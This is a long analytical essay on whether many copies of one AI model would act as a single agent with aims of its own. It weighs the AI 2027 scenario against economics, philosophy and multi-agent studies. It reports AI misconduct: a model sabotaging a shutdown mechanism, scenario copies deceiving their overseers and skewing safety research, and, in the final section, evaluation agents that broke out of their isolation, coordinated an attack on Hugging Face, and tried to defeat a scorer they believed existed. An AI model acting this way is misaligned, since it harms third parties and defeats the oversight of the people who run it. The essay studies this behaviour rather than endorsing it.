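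If the copies send back only summaries, the old difficulty returns. Suppose each of 300,000 copies writes one page a day, and a human reads a page in two minutes. A copy working at 50 times human speed would need more than eight days to read one day's pages. Many copies would have to divide up the reading and pass shorter summaries upwards, roughly as middle managers do now. The copies at the top could then make mistakes out of ignorance even if every copy below them had the same aims. Changing the weights directly would avoid this, but Patel doesn't explain how it would work. He suggests in a footnote that a narrow channel might be an advantage, because brevity forces the sender to work out what matters.

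Patel expects the principal–agent problem between the firm's shareholders and its AI managers to get worse, because the managers would know almost everything about the business while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. OpenBrain's leaders would be in the shareholders' position. Unity among the copies therefore would not solve their problem, and it would remove internal disagreements that might have helped to solve it.

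Robin Hanson, the economist who doubted that agency losses would end in catastrophe, had already described a world of copied workers in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run it on a computer. An employer could then train one emulation, or "em", for a job and copy it a million times. Hanson expects the copies of one person to form a "clan", and in a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he expected a few clans to dominate each occupation, as a few firms now dominate each kind of product.

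Hanson accepts that copies have even stronger reasons to cooperate with each other than relatives do, but in another Overcoming Bias post he argues that employers would see this as a danger. Farming societies relied on family clans, and industrial societies had to weaken them, because factories and cities need people who will move, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers. Firms that employ ems would likewise watch for clan nepotism and avoid depending on any one clan.

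OpenBrain does the opposite, using copies of Agent-4 to do its research, guard its network and help monitor Agent-4's own training. Hanson's employers can choose among many clans, each copied from a different person. OpenBrain has only its own few models, and each is so much better than the last that using an older one as a counterweight would mean giving up a lot of capability. Hanson's argument shows that a unified workforce is partly the employer's choice, but not that the copies would be any less unified once the employer had chosen one.

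### Acting alike and following one plan

Shared weights and shared memory can each unite copies, and either can exist without the other. Copies with the same weights tend to make similar choices in similar circumstances, even if they have never communicated. Shared memory also lets them follow a single plan.

Shared dispositions are enough to make the copies act as one agent when every copy has to do the same sort of thing. Suppose 1,000 copies each write up one experiment for the humans, and each result could fairly be called either "promising" or "unclear". If the weights incline a copy to choose "promising", the reports will all lean the same way. Among 1,000 human scientists, some would be more pessimistic than others, and a careful reader could compare their reports. The copies have no plan for anyone to discover, and no copy needs to know what the others wrote.

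Shared dispositions fail when the copies have to do different things. Suppose 1,000 copies must search 1,000 servers for a security hole, one server each, without communicating. If they reason identically, they all pick the same server, so a crowd of strangers with different hunches would do better. If each copy picks at random, they cover about 632 servers, because many picks coincide. With a shared list that assigns each copy a server, they cover all 1,000. They could manage without a list if each knew its own number from 1 to 1,000 and took the matching server, but somebody would first have to number them.

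A long deception needs shared memory for a similar reason. Hiding Agent-5's real purpose takes weeks, and a lie one copy tells on Monday has to be consistent with what another says on Thursday. The isolated copies that OpenBrain questions in the slowdown ending can't keep their lies consistent in this way.

Similarity might also help copies whose interests conflict. Suppose two copies on separate projects each decide whether to ask for more chips than they need. If both ask modestly, each project gains 3. If both exaggerate, each gains 1. If only one exaggerates, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Exaggerating pays better whatever the other copy does, so two ordinary self-interested people would probably both do it. But a copy may reason that the other, having the same weights, will probably choose as it does. If p is the chance that they choose alike:

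- expected gain from asking modestly: 3p
- expected gain from exaggerating: p + 5(1 − p)

Asking modestly is the better choice when p, the probability that both copies choose the same way, is more than 5/7 (about 71%), and copies in matching situations might well agree more often than that. Decision theorists disagree about whether a copy should reason this way. One school holds that an agent should weigh only what its choice causes, and one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. So whether similarity leads to cooperation depends on how the model reasons as well as on how alike its copies are.

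The difficulty disappears if neither copy cares which project gets the chips. The two projects together gain 6 if both copies ask modestly, 5 if one exaggerates and 2 if both do, so copies that cared only about the total would ask modestly without needing to reason about each other. The single-actor view usually assumes that copies care only about the total.

### Istanbul or Copenhagen

Copies with identical weights can still have different aims, because an aim can refer to whoever has it. Two people who both want to marry the same man would word their wish the same way, but they are rivals. Philosophers call such goals indexical, after words like "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where.

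In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask which AI the law should hold responsible when something goes wrong, and they propose counting agents by their goals. On their view, several copies are one agent if they pursue one coherent set of goals, and several agents if they pursue separate goals.

Their illustration is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, a court that always punishes Anna for Betty's crimes won't deter Betty. But if both are content as long as either of them succeeds, punishing only the guilty twin won't work either, because the innocent one will confess while the other carries on. In that case the court has to treat them as one. So whether the court should treat the twins as one depends on what they want, even though their bodies and genes are the same in both cases.

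Arbel and colleagues then describe two threads, or running conversations, of one model, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. It is hard to tell whether they are allies. Both might be fairly pleased if the user gets to fly anywhere, or each might do whatever it takes to get its own itinerary booked.

How hard two copies would fight depends on how much each values the other's success. Suppose there is money for only one flight, and each copy values its own booking at 10 and the other's at b. A fight gives each an even chance of winning and lowers each copy's payoff by c.

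- expected value of fighting: (10 + b)/2 − c
- value of giving way: b

A copy will fight rather than give way when the cost of fighting, c, is less than (10 − b)/2. If b is 9, it won't fight at a cost of 0.5, but if b is 0, it will fight at any cost below 5. Copies of one model can therefore be allies to different degrees, and their instructions may matter as much as their weights. Both copies would do better with a coin toss than a fight, if each could trust the other to accept the result.

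The problem can arise even between exact copies. Arbel and colleagues imagine a copy of Claude, Anthropic's model, that controls a company's money and examines its own goals. If it finds that it wants all the copies together to help their users, it can safely give an exact copy full control. But if it wants to be the one who helps, an exact copy is a competitor, because that copy would spend the money on being the helper itself.

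Arbel and colleagues suggest that some current models extend their self-interest to their copies, though the evidence is slight. They cite tests by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt included a warning that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues reason that losing one copy seems to matter less when others exist. That is a possible reading, but the warning also makes the prompt sound more like a story in which a machine fights for its life, and a model might simply continue the story.

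AI 2027 describes Agent-4's drives loosely enough that its copies could have either a shared goal or separate ones. Any copy's code could satisfy "write code that works", but another listed drive is to speed up "the codebase I'm working on". Two copies with the second drive and different codebases would want the same chips for different purposes. The phrase is informal and may not mean much, but the scenario depends on the copies caring about a common result and doesn't explain why they would.

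Training in teams may partly explain why the copies would act as one agent. Agent-3 learns to cooperate on tasks where a thousand copies share one score, so a copy might come to care about the group's result instead of its own. But the group would most naturally be the thousand copies on its task, and nothing in this training would make them care about the other 249,000. The larger virtual corporations that train Agent-4 might extend this concern to everyone with the same weights, or only to everyone on the same project.

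### When a group has aims that its members lack

Even if the copies work together, the collective may not be an agent with aims of its own. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) is the standard philosophical treatment of when human groups are agents. On their account, an agent has beliefs about the world, goals for it, and the ability to act on those beliefs to achieve those goals. Commuters who all open umbrellas when it rains don't form an agent, because the crowd has no aim of its own. A court or a company can form one if its procedures produce reasonably consistent judgments and it acts on them.

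A group's judgments can also differ from those of its members. Suppose three managing copies must decide whether their team should ask for more chips. They agree that it should ask only if it needs them, chips are available, and the humans won't object. Each copy has read different reports.

| | Team needs more chips | Chips are free | Humans won't object | Team should ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
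| Copy A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Copy B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Copy C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the copies vote on the request itself, they unanimously reject it, although each reason for it has majority support. If they vote on the reasons and let the conclusion follow, the team asks for the chips, even though no copy would have asked on its own. List and Pettit show that any procedure, not just majority voting, will sometimes produce an inconsistent group view if it settles each issue only from the members' views on that issue and treats all issues and all members alike. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes go against what most of its members think about a particular issue.

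So AI 2027 makes no conceptual mistake in giving a collective aims that its copies lack. Those aims can still depend on the copies, since the copies' views and the voting procedure together determine what the group does. But the example works only because the three copies read different reports. If they had read the same ones and reasoned alike, their views would have matched and the team's view would have been the same as theirs. The more alike the copies are, the less often a collective can differ from its members in this way. The example also gives no reason to expect a collective to want growth, because the same procedure could just as easily make a team give up chips that every copy wanted to keep.

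### Does the collective have drives of its own?

AI 2027 relies on a more specific claim than that a group can differ from its members, namely that its collective seeks to survive and grow, partly because groups that fail to do so lose out to others.

That reason works for human companies because there are millions of them and many fail. Arbel and colleagues rely on the same mechanism in their legal proposal, the "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AIs would run. A corporation whose AI managers gave control to AIs with other goals would waste its money and computing power and fail, so the surviving corporations would tend to pursue one coherent set of goals. This selection requires many corporations with separate assets. OpenBrain has one Agent-4 collective, and its nearest rival is in China. Competition might shape the collective's subdivisions, which could number in the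 hundreds, but it can't have eliminated many whole collectives.

Subdivisions can compete only if they differ, yet AI 2027 also treats the collective as nearly free of factions. Three readings of the text avoid a contradiction, and they lead to different predictions.

| Reading | Source of the drive | Does it need rival groups? | A new copy with an empty memory | If OpenBrain erases the shared memory |
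|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Weights that training has shaped on group tasks | Only during training | Protects the collective from the start | The drive stays |
| Task | The work each group has to do | No | Protects its own task and nothing else | The drive lasts as long as the work does |
| Selection | Habits in the shared memory, which spread as successful groups grow | Yes, all the time | Shows no special concern for any group | The drive disappears and may slowly return |

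Under the training reading, the competition ends before Agent-4 starts work. Training gave the weights a loyalty to the collective, like a soldier's to his regiment, which fits the near-absence of factions. But if every copy has this loyalty, then each one has the drive to preserve the collective and lacks only a wish to save itself. The reading also explains subdivisions poorly, unless the loyalty is to "my team". In that case, the teams may become rivals.

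On the task reading, a group defends its chips because its work needs them. Subdivisions can have such drives without forming anything like factions, because they disagree about resources but agree on the collective's purpose. The drive should then be easy to switch off. A team would give up its chips if it learned that another team could do its job better or that the job no longer needed doing. Human departments seldom do that, because their members would lose their jobs. If Agent-4's subdivisions kept their chips after finishing their work, the task reading would be wrong.

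The selection reading is closest to the scenario's remark about losing out to others, and it makes the most use of the collective's decade of internal history. Suppose 10% of the copies belong to groups that ask for extra chips whenever they can, and those groups grow 5% faster each internal month than the rest. After ten internal years, they would contain more than 97% of the copies, without any copy having planned it. For OpenBrain, the change would take about two calendar months.

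Whether the collective becomes greedier or stays as it was depends heavily on how well the habit lasts. If one in twenty of these copies loses it every internal month, perhaps because new copies start from the same weights and don't read the old notes, the habit shrinks instead of spreading. AI 2027 gives no figure for this rate, and a small change in it would change the result.

The selection reading is compatible with "nearly free of factions" if a faction means a group with different ultimate aims. Branches of one bank compete for budget without wanting to take over the bank. Patel similarly suggests that an automated firm might give more capital and computing power to its best-performing departments. He adds that such a firm needs an outside measure of success, normally profit, or its internal planning may drift away from reality. OpenBrain's outside measure is largely the judgment of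 people and older models who struggle to follow the work, so a subdivision could grow by looking productive even if it wasn't.

Habits need shared memory to outlast the copies that started them. But if every subdivision reads the same memory, a successful habit soon spreads to all of them, leaving few differences for selection to act on. Agent-4 would then be more like one actor, and its drives would have to come from its training or its tasks instead. If the subdivisions keep separate notes, their differences last and selection can continue for the whole internal decade. By then, though, they might disagree about more than chips, and it would no longer be accurate to describe them all with "Agent-4 thinks that".

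## The sceptical view: tools that coordinate badly and have no agenda

Anyone who sees Agent-4 as a disloyal staff, a firm capturing its regulator or one agent in many places assumes that it wants something of its own and that its copies can work together to get it. Sceptics doubt both assumptions. They suspect that *AI 2027* calls a very large number of running programs a workforce and then attributes to them the features of one, such as managers, ambitions and secrets kept from their employer.

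### Errors, misuse and wants

The best-known version of this doubt is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, which they see in both utopian and dystopian forecasts. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they expect people to keep directing even very advanced AI. A tool under human direction can still do great harm, but the cause is error or misuse.

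If a navigation app kept sending lorries down lanes that were too narrow for them, drivers might say that it liked back roads, but nobody would try to find out what else it liked. Someone would just add the lane widths to the map. A sceptic would treat Agent-3's invented data the same way, as the result of faulty scoring in training that better scoring would fix, and would see no need to explain it by what Agent-3 "wants".

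Saying that a chess program wants to protect its queen is a quick way to predict its moves, because it will look for a way to protect the queen even in positions nobody has played before. But the same program does nothing to stop its opponent from switching off the computer. The AI 2027 scenario depends on Agent-4 having wants that extend far beyond the coding tasks it trained on, to the future of the company. AI 2027 describes its account of how Agent-4 acquires these wants as speculation.

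If Agent-4 has an agenda, its mistakes should show a pattern. If its copies make 1,000 errors in alignment research through carelessness alone, about as many should make Agent-4 look dangerous as make it look safe. If 900 make it look safe, carelessness is a poor explanation. A sceptic could reply that training may have produced this bias without any plan, because OpenBrain's graders like reassuring results. The scenario's noise result is harder to explain this way, since a bias towards good news wouldn't obviously shrink when someone adds noise to the model.

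Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people test a system on minor decisions before they trust it with important ones. In a famous thought experiment, a machine turns the whole world into paperclips because its owner asked for paperclips. A machine that took orders so literally would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a good reason to worry less about clumsy machines. But OpenBrain does put Agent-3 through this kind of probation, and a model that behaved well to gain trust would pass it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

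Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slow. In slides on the essay, Narayanan separates inventing a capability from turning it into products and from getting people to use them, and notes that a model's test scores don't show whether a product is useful. Their May 2025 post *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no threshold of capability will have sudden effects. Usage so far fits their view. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public API.

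Slow adoption has little effect on the copies inside OpenBrain, however. A company can use its own coding model on its own code without any customers, and OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-4 in-house. The argument is stronger against the scenario's account of 2028, when Agent-5 transforms the economy within months.

### An instruction passed down six levels

Even if the copies had an agenda, they would have to act on it together, and large organisations are bad at this. Oliver Williamson's economics paper *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) tries to explain why firms don't grow without limit. A manager can direct only so many people, so a bigger firm needs more levels of management, and each level passes on only part of what the top intended. Williamson called this control loss. He illustrated it with an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person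 copied the previous person's drawing, and after eighteen drawings a picture of an owl had become recognisably a cat.

If one copy of Agent-4 directs ten others, each of those directs ten more, and so on, there are 100,000 copies five steps down and there would be a million six steps down. A collective of 300,000 therefore needs six steps.

share of the intention that arrives = (share each level passes on)⁶

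If each level passes on 90%, about 53% arrives at the bottom. If each passes on 99%, about 94% does.

The same arithmetic limits the size of a firm. Suppose a worker produces $100 a day if she does exactly what the top managers intended, and costs $60 a day including her share of managers' pay. If 90% of their intent survives each step down the hierarchy, she produces about $66 after four steps but only $59 after five, so the firm should stop at four. At 99%, it could extend to fifty steps, which would require far more workers than there are people on Earth. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on how much intent survives each step, and nobody knows what that figure would be for copies of Agent-4.

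There are reasons to expect copies to lose little of an instruction at each level. If they share a memory, the lowest copy can read the original instruction, which then passes through one reader instead of six. A copy with the same weights as the copy that wrote it will probably resolve its ambiguities in the same way. With no careers to protect, copies also have less reason to slant their reports. Their speed is a limited help, because a manager who thinks 50 times faster also has subordinates who produce 50 times more, but it does make checking quick. An hour-long meeting takes little more than a minute. If a round of questions caught half the misunderstandings at each level, the share of instructions understood correctly at each level would rise from 90% to 95%, and the share that reached the bottom would rise from 53% to about 74%.

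Shared memory only helps with passing instructions down, though. The copies at the top still depend on summaries to learn what the copies below them are doing.

Control loss is also a reason to doubt a conspiracy in particular. The 47% that is lost would consist of thousands of separate misreadings pulling in different directions, so OpenBrain would face confusion rather than a mutiny. A secret plan would have to pass through the same levels as ordinary orders while staying hidden from the monitors. The copies could avoid most of this only if training had given them all the same hidden aim, because they would then need to pass on only the details.

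Even a perfectly run collective would be limited by the computing power available for experiments. At 50 times human speed, 300,000 copies do as much thinking as 15 million people, or 5,000 times OpenBrain's original staff of about 3,000. Yet in AI 2027 they make algorithmic progress only about 50 times faster, because the company is "heavily bottlenecked on compute to run experiments".

AI 2027 suggests that the spare thinking would go into work such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Agent-4 favours it partly because it takes a lot of thought and relatively few chips. Office politics also needs few experiments, so the shortage of chips slows the copies least in the activities that AI 2027 presents as most worrying.

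### When a team beats one agent

Researchers can already measure how well AI agents work together, at least in small groups. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work. In the third, the agents debated with each other, and the fourth had a coordinator but also allowed some direct contact between agents. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and type of task.

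| Type of task | Success rate of one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The team columns show relative changes, so +81% means that success in financial analysis rose from 35% to 63%. Across all the tasks, the teams did 0.3% worse on average, but the results varied widely.

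Teams did well on finance because the work divides naturally. One agent could read the news about a merger, another could read the company's official filings and a third could study its operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks had to be done in sequence. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to do the crafting, so two of the three did needless work that used up the budget.

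That budget was small, at about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, and a team that spent much of it on messages had little left to think with. The number of turns that agents took also rose faster than the number of agents:

turns = 2.72 × (number of agents + 0.5)^1.724

By the formula, doubling a large team would more than triple the number of turns it takes. The thousand copies that cooperate on Agent-3's training tasks would take about 400,000 turns, against seven for a single agent. But Kim and colleagues tested no more than nine agents, so this figure only shows how steeply turns rise in small teams. They say nobody knows whether large collectives would organise themselves in useful ways or get stuck communicating.

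They also proposed a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and to hurt above that. The evidence for this threshold weakens once the statistics account for the data covering only six types of task. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations. Their team of agents had a planner that talked to the customer, an agent that worked the database and an adviser on company policy. The team did 28 percentage points worse than a single agent on average. Without a limit on its budget, it at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

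The test was harsher than it should have been, because the planner never saw the descriptions of the tools that the database agent used. When the planner ordered changes to records, the database agent followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. The planner therefore lost control after one step, though some of the departures from its orders may have been sensible corrections. Yang and Shi disclose the flaw, and they used small or inexpensive models, so their result shows how easily a team can go wrong more than how well one could perform.

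Stronger models don't remove the difficulty. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two agents separate requests that affected the same code. One request might be to ignore capitalization when sorting a list, and the other to allow sorting in reverse. Each agent rewrites the same line, and the combined program usually satisfies only one request.

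When a single copy of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, handled both requests, it succeeded in 62% of such conflicting cases. Two copies that didn't know about each other succeeded in 16%. Where the two changes only had to fit together, the rate fell from 86% with one copy to 57% with two. Telling each copy that the other existed made little difference, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents tended to write about the right things, but they read messages late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

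This counts against the idea that identical weights are enough to make copies act as one. It is weaker evidence about OpenBrain's copies, which share an employer and have trained together, because the two copies here worked for different people with different requests.

Long projects are a fairer test. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents build whole programs, alone or with up to 20 helpers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two later models. On randomly chosen tasks, the helpers raised the share of tests passed by 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks. On one of these, rebuilding a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests and a team passed 77%.

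Much of that gain came from checking. When Lyu and colleagues added a sentence telling the single agent to examine the original program thoroughly first, it reached 75% at a fraction of the team's cost. A later model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 88% alone without the reminder, and helpers added only two points. A single agent that worked for hours in one conversation kept making small edits to the same code, and it made faster early progress if it periodically started again with an empty context. So one agent could get part of the apparent benefit of teamwork by checking its work and restarting.

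Teams did overtake single agents late in the longest runs, where both worked until a budget of up to 20 hours ran out. This held even at equal cost, unless the teams' code broke. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system that gives each agent a defined piece of work, with requirements for accepting it, and has the results reviewed before other agents build on them. This raised completion of long command-line tasks by 10 to 15 points with three different models. According to *SwarmBench* (2026), how well the lead agent arranges the parallel work matters more than the number of agents running at once.

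For everyday work, *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, recommends staying with one agent until there is a clear case for exploring many possibilities at once. It cites an estimate that teams of agents use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) adds that one agent with a library of written skills can come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens, until the library contains too many easily confused skills.

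AI research includes both kinds of work. Running thousands of small experiments resembles the financial analysis, since each can go ahead without the others, and this is most of what Agent-3's copies do by June 2027. Designing a successor is closer to building one large program, in which every part has to fit. The studies therefore make it more believable that many copies could run experiments in parallel than that they could work together as a corporation.

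### The laboratories' own agents

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents at a time were working on one of its internal platforms. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It rated none of that work fully autonomous, and its own models made the ratings.

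Thirty thousand is a tenth of the number of Agent-4 copies and ten times OpenBrain's human staff. But a count of running agents doesn't show whether they work together. A large city may have 30,000 people riding in taxis at once without those people forming an organisation.

In June 2026, Anthropic described three possible futures, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the development while people still choose its direction, so that 100 people could do the work of 100,000. In the third, AI systems design their own successors, as Agent-4 does, and Anthropic admits that it lacks good intuitions about what that would look like. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company places itself on the second path and that human code review is already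 its bottleneck. On that path, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that people stay in charge, even if they underestimate the speed of change.

OpenAI's agents also need human help. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that month that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. If each such task had an independent 50% chance of needing a person, a chain of ten would finish without help about once in a thousand attempts. But an intervention may only be an answer to a question, and a company could train its agents to ask each other.

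A sceptic who relies on either company's figure is relying on a snapshot of something that is changing fast. Anthropic's figure was less than 1% in February and more than a quarter six months later. Agents that need supervision can also still behave badly. The Stack reports that an OpenAI team saw its agents using the internet in forbidden ways a month before a swarm of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

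### The reply that the claim concerns later systems

AI 2027 is consistent with nearly all of the performance evidence. In its story, Agent-2's copies work badly in large groups, and the corporation appears only after group training and shared vectors. Kim and colleagues leave open whether shared vectors would make a difference, because they measured agents that had to put everything into words. They expect that agents sharing their internal activations directly might scale differently. The failures that Mediratta and colleagues saw, such as leaving messages unread, also look like habits that training could correct.

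Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He disputed their claims that adoption will be slow and that controlling AI systems will be enough without aligning them. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) covers much of the same ground with newer evidence, and its author suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true.

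The claim is about later systems, so today's results don't refute it, but it can still be tested because the scenario describes what has to change first. Developers could train models in large groups and let them share vectors. If those teams still did no better than one agent with the same computing power, the scenario's corporation would look much less likely. The results of Lyu and colleagues offer some support to both sides. The advantage of teams shrank as single agents learned to check their own work, but it reappeared in the longest runs, and the projects in the scenario are far longer than 20 hours.

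This reply is about coordination and does little to show that the copies would have an agenda. Even in the scenario, Agent-3's corporation isn't plotting anything. A sceptic could accept every prediction about group training and shared vectors and still expect OpenBrain to get only a faster, better organised Agent-3.

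## Do copies organise themselves and pursue a shared aim? The evidence of 2026

In the team experiments, researchers chose the number of agents and gave each one a job. AI 2027 goes further, claiming that copies would organise themselves and use the organisation for purposes nobody gave them. The self-organisation came close to happening at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents that should have been working alone formed a group and attacked another company. People still disagree about whether copies would use an organisation for purposes nobody gave them.

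### From a request for help to a workforce

OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to attack software with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Some had enough computing budget to run for days, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents got past the isolation meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet.

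The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. If the "tens of thousands" of agents numbered at least 20,000, no more than about 6% used the board. Those that did usually had an impossible task. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give access to the flag.

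One such agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, started the main board on the evening of 8 July. After concluding that the intended solution couldn't work and noticing traces of other agents, it left a message asking for ideas. Other agents found the message and worked out how to reply. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. Some agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, but it never attracted as many users.

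About ten hours after the main board began, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself and asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent them, reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research. This successor decided to delegate and sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents that received one often passed part of it on to others. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to the successor.

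Its leadership was limited. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from perhaps 20% on 9 July to 5% two days later. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face. Fewer than 4,000 messages coordinated work, compared with about 37,000 that shared information or ideas and 19,000 that contained questions or requests.

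The agents also developed rules. An agent could declare itself the owner of a shared file, ask others to hold off changing it, or veto a proposal. One team had agreed that only one member, B, would write to a shared file. The file disappeared and B didn't answer. Another member, D, had a spare copy, but restoring it might break the rule. D looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and put the file back. When B returned, it thanked D.

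The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a riskier step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, then took their silence as consent. Another complained that somebody had overwritten its work even though it had asked everyone to wait. On 13 July an agent posted under another's name by mistake. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this purpose.

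On the morning of 11 July, an agent showed that it could get data out of Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects. Among 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, the share taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. A few coordinators divided the work into "lanes". The attackers reached private code and data. Then, early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

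### Giving up a result for the group

Within hours of the board's founding, the agents could work out the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check each agent's record and reject any flag not found by the intended method. An agent that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to notice. OpenAI ran no such check, so any of these agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

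The mistake lasted because an agent stopped running once it handed in its flag, so it couldn't tell the others whether the flag had worked. Hundreds of agents, nearly all running on the same model, therefore spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Copies with the same weights are likely to misread the same paper in the same way.

To learn about the scorer, some agents arranged for a report to reach the board after their own run had ended. This could spoil their own scores and helped only other agents. The successor assigned certain agents to recruit volunteers, preferably ones with little budget left. One recruiter pressed a volunteer that had tried to delay, reminding it that it was already poisoned, that the result would help hundreds, and that it had made a commitment. The volunteer apparently went ahead. In a different experiment, an agent announced a risky test and never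 reported back, and the others warned each other not to repeat the test.

Not every agent was willing. The agent that first proposed sending reports after the end of a run, which called itself 49903, prepared an ambitious version but removed it minutes before finishing. It had estimated the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20% and thought the group already had enough evidence.

A modest concern for others is enough to explain both choices. An agent should make the sacrifice if

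loss to its own chance of passing < w × extra passes it expects among the others

where w is how much it values another agent's success compared with its own. Suppose the information would raise the chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point for each of 300 other agents, which comes to 0.3 extra passes. A poisoned agent that gives itself a 2% chance will volunteer if w is above about 0.07. An agent with an 80% chance and a one-in-five risk of spoiling it stands to lose 16 points, so it will volunteer only if w is above 0.53. With w at 0.2, the poisoned agent volunteers and the other refuses. (The figures are invented, and the agents did no such sums on the board.)

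The agents' written reasoning fits this pattern. One agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left, until other agents urged it on. It then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about the group's total would not have needed to establish that its own prospects were poor. In the terms Arbel and colleagues use for their two flight-booking copies, these agents had their own aims and also placed some value on the aims of others.

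### What the attackers wanted

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
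| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The attack was mostly a very indirect attempt to pass a test. The main motive was to understand the scorer for about 60 of the 100 agents, and to find solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, but the order is still informative, since only about a fifth of the agents mentioned helping others.

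The agents helped each other even when doing so had no clear benefit for their own task. They shared discoveries freely and left notes for others before their runs ended. Wijk and colleagues saw little explicit trading of favours and no sign of agents free-riding on others' work.

The investigators think the group reached several results that even a single very long-lived agent would probably have missed. It collected evidence about the scorer that no agent could have collected alone, and it built easier versions of many of the programs the agents were supposed to break into. However, up to 13 July it never found a general way to beat the scorer. The investigators can't tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. Kim and colleagues had found that teams often do worse than a single agent with the same budget, but nobody has made that comparison for this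 group.

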